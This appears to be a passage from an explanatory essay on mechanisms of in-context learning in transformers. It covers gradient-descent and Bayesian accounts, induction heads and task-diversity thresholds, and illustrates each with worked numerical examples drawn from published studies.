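Some researchers have looked for the learning method inside the network. A transformer processes text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each token, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the key of each token in the context, which gives a match score, and then uses the scores to combine the values:

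> output = sum over tokens of (value × match between key and query)

Standard transformers first turn the scores into proportions with softmax. "Linear" attention leaves this step out.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one linear attention layer can do the work of one step of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt contains two examples, an input of 1 with the answer 2, and an input of 2 with the answer 4. The task is to find a weight *w* so that *w* × input gives the answer. Gradient descent starts from a weight of 0 and uses a step size of 0.2. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

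> slope of the loss = −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10
>
> new weight = 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2
>
> prediction for an input of 3 = 2 × 3 = 6

An attention layer can use the example inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query:

> match scores: 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6
>
> prediction = 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

The results always agree, because both methods multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. The layer never stores the learned weight of 2. Its own weights contain only the recipe, and they stay the same for every prompt. (von Oswald and colleagues average the errors instead of adding them, so their step size in this example would be 0.4.)

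This shows what a layer can do, but training might have produced something else, so the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new problems, mostly with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step. Its weights were also almost identical to the designed ones after a correction for scale, and a layer with weights halfway between the two worked equally well. On inputs outside the training range, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

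Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, worked on the same idea in parallel. They proved that a transformer can carry out gradient descent or ridge regression, with its penalty on large weights. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on problems with eight inputs and no noise. Its predictions agreed closely with ordinary least squares and much less well with one step of gradient descent. The two methods can give very different answers, as they do if the second example is an input of 3 with the answer 6:

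> one gradient step: weight = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 6 × 3) = 4 → prediction for an input of 3 = 12
>
> least squares: weight = (2 × 1 + 6 × 3) ÷ (1² + 3²) = 2 → prediction for an input of 3 = 6

So even on simple problems, a large transformer doesn't just take one gradient step. It resembled different standard methods depending on its depth and the noise in the data. Akyürek and colleagues also recovered the learned weights from the activity of the later layers, which is some evidence that the network computes them.

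*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that practical transformers use softmax, and that these results depend on linear regression and on tokens that contain both an input and its answer. Von Oswald and colleagues had partly addressed these objections. With softmax, the agreement with gradient descent was worse but still good. When they put inputs and answers in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to join them in its first layer and matched one gradient step. But they used small transformers and simple problems, and expected to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

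### Copying what came next

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied models trained on ordinary text. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs side by side. They had earlier found a kind they called an induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This takes two heads in different layers:

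- A head in an earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. The token for "Dursley" then carries a record that it came after "Mrs".
- When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head matches it with that record and raises the probability of "Dursley".

The method works on random sequences too, so the model doesn't need to have seen the pair in training. Olsson and colleagues suggested that similar heads match things that are only roughly alike. An English word and its French translation earlier in a prompt could then help the model translate a different English word.

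"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. This definition is much broader than learning a task from examples. Language models are designed to use earlier text to predict later text, so in this broader sense the ability was already known, and people came to find it remarkable only later, as happened with some astronomical anomalies.

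In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that, on average, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early in it. Induction heads formed during the same period. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

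Induction heads and in-context learning could have appeared at the same time because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. One-layer models had never formed induction heads or shown much in-context learning. The researchers changed the attention calculation so that each key could include information from the previous token, which lets a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models then improved at in-context learning, as expected if induction heads were responsible, and models with more layers improved earlier in training than before. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

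The evidence for large models is weaker, and Olsson and colleagues called it correlational. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. When induction heads appeared, the models may also have been learning to combine layers in general, which would have made other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads.

Later work explains part of the timing. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same coincidence in a small transformer, where the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the weights of a simplified transformer can change in only 19 independent directions during training, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The time the induction head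 takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

### How many tasks the training includes

In Xie and colleagues' theory, a model picks the best match from the tasks behind its training data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested whether transformers are limited to those tasks. They trained transformers on prompts from a fixed set of regression tasks and varied the size of the set. They then compared the transformers' predictions with those of two ideal methods, a memorizing method that assumes every prompt comes from one of the training tasks and ridge regression, which assumes the task could be any regression task.

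A small case shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 5", and the prompt again contains an input of 1 with the answer 2 and an input of 2 with the answer 4. With the amount of noise the researchers used (a variance of 0.25):

> memorizing: "multiply by 1" fits far better than "multiply by 5" → prediction for an input of 3 = 3
>
> ridge regression: weight = (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) ÷ (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 1.90 → prediction for an input of 3 = 5.7

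The true rule is "multiply by 2", which gives 6. The memorizing method can't find it, however many examples the prompt contains.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more prompts from the same tasks brought a transformer closer to memorizing. Above the threshold, more prompts brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost as well as possible. In a smaller transformer, the threshold was about 2,900 tasks.

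The memorizing method would have given a lower training loss even above the threshold, so these transformers did better on new tasks by not fully minimizing that loss. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. This rules out one Bayesian account but not all of them, because ridge regression is also a Bayesian method, with a prior that allows any weights but makes small ones more likely.

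The gradient-descent account is also consistent with this experiment, since a network could carry out ridge regression step by step. Bayes's rule specifies which answer is best given some starting beliefs, and gradient descent is a way to calculate an answer. The two accounts conflict only when someone claims that one set of starting beliefs or one procedure covers every case.

### An ability that can fade

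In the regression experiments, the smaller transformers trained on up to about 1,000 tasks behaved most like ridge regression partway through training, then less like it as training continued. Researchers call this transient generalization. The network generalizes before it memorizes, which is the reverse of the order in grokking.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading by a competition between memorizing and generalizing. One of their three tasks was to predict the next ball from an urn after seeing several draws. A model can memorize the contents of every urn in its training data, or it can use the proportions in the draws, which works for any urn. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training urns but is more complex. In a simplified version of their theory, training favors whichever method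 has the lower total:

> amount of training × loss + complexity

Suppose the general method has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 10, while memorizing has a loss of 0.49 and a complexity of 110. The general method has the advantage until training reaches 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 units, and then memorizing takes over. Doubling the number of urns adds more to memorize and makes it harder to tell from a few draws which urn they came from. If this raises the complexity of memorizing to 210 and its loss to 0.492, the change comes at 200 ÷ 0.008 = 25,000 units, so the ability lasts two and a half times as long.

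Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time before fading would grow faster than the number of tasks, and their experiments confirmed it. Their full theory, which has three adjustable numbers, also predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they had not used to set those numbers.

The same trade-off explains why the order differs from grokking. In modular arithmetic, the rule gets every training example right, so a network gains little by continuing to memorize. The general method in these experiments does slightly worse than memorizing on the training tasks, so a network trained for long enough eventually memorizes them.

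Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the competing methods inside a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences of ten symbols in which the chance of each symbol depends only on the one before it. The general method is to count. If A has appeared ten times and B came next seven times, the estimated chance of B after A is 70 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes this rule. The network does this counting with an induction head. To use memorized probabilities, it has a different mechanism that summarizes the whole sequence, identifies its source and adjusts the later layers to match.

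Gibson and colleagues found evidence of two thresholds in the number of sources:

- Below the lower one, the memorizing mechanism forms first and the network never learns the general method.
- Between the two, the network generalizes first and later memorizes, which they interpret as a form of overfitting.
- Above the upper one, there are too many sources to store, and the general method seems to last indefinitely.

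As the number of sources approaches the upper threshold, the time before the ability fades grows roughly with the inverse square of the remaining distance, so halving the distance makes the ability last about four times as long. The researchers also derived how the time an induction head takes to form should depend on sequence length, and confirmed this in a standard transformer.

These results suggest that either account can be right, at least for small transformers. The same network can use an induction head or identify a known task, depending on the data it was trained on and how long it was trained.

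### Whether large models behave as Bayesians

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested larger models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses. A Bayesian who has seen some tosses and then imagines more should not, on average, change their estimate of the chance of heads, because imagined tosses contain no new information.

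Suppose a Bayesian starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and then sees six heads in ten tosses:

> probability of heads on the next toss: 7/12 = 58.3%
>
> after an imagined head: 8/13 = 61.5%; after an imagined tail: 7/13 = 53.8%
>
> average: (7/12 × 8/13) + (5/12 × 7/13) = 58.3%

Falck and colleagues had the models continue the data and checked whether their predictions drifted. The predictions stayed about the same on average over short continuations but drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as Bayes's rule requires. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

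That conclusion depends on what the models should assume about the data. Order matters in nearly all text, so a Bayesian with realistic beliefs about text might not treat a row of results as interchangeable. Order also matters in the artificial documents that Xie and colleagues used, and models trained on them were sensitive to the order of the examples. The test counts against the idea that language models handle a list of data as a statistician would, but it doesn't rule out Bayesian inference about what kind of text they are processing.

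*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from artificial tasks to large language models in practical use. The extended account is also meant to cover activation steering, in which researchers influence a model by changing its internal activity instead of its prompt.

### Old mathematics and ordinary text

None of these explanations changes the rules of training, and their main ideas are older than GPT-3. Bayes's rule dates from the eighteenth century. Von Oswald and colleagues trace parts of their account to an error-correcting rule from 1960 and to "fast weights", a 1992 proposal for networks with rapidly changing connections. Induction heads were discovered more recently, but the idea behind them, copying what followed an earlier match, is simple.

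| Explanation | Question it answers | Existing idea it uses | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | How can a model tell which task the examples come from? | Bayes's rule | Longer examples improve accuracy |
| von Oswald and colleagues | How can fixed weights fit a new rule? | Gradient descent | Trained weights match the designed ones |
| Olsson and colleagues | Which parts of the network do it? | Copying a repeated pattern | One-layer models learn in context once they can form induction heads |
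| Wurgaft and colleagues | When does a network memorize instead? | Trading fit against simplicity | The time before fading grows faster than the number of tasks |

In-context learning is an anomaly that researchers are resolving within the existing theory, judging by the same tests that applied to grokking. The mistaken assumption was that a network with fixed weights can only apply what it has already learned, when its weights can also encode a way of learning. The work also meets Lakatos's standard, most clearly because it made a prediction about one-layer models that could easily have been wrong.

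The explanations are much better for small networks than for models like GPT-3. In the regression experiments, researchers trained transformers only on prompts full of examples, so it isn't very surprising that the transformers learned to use examples. GPT-3's training text contained few passages in that form. Xie and colleagues give one reason why ordinary text might be enough, which is that inferring what a coherent document is about helps a model predict it. Olsson and colleagues give another, which is that text repeats itself, so copying earlier patterns lowers the loss. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows how much each contributes to GPT-3's ability to learn a task.

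The thresholds are also hard to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues could count their training tasks because they had created them, but there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a collection of web pages. Researchers therefore can't use a threshold to predict whether a language model will generalize or memorize.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that several interpretations of in-context learning coexist. They can all be partly right, because a language model may handle different tasks in different ways. Without examples, GPT-3 solved 8.26 percent of the words with inserted symbols, so it could occasionally do the task from an instruction alone. The examples may have taught it a new procedure or only made it more likely to use one it already had. Brown and colleagues favored the first explanation because such words seemed unlikely to appear in the training text, but could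 not confirm it.
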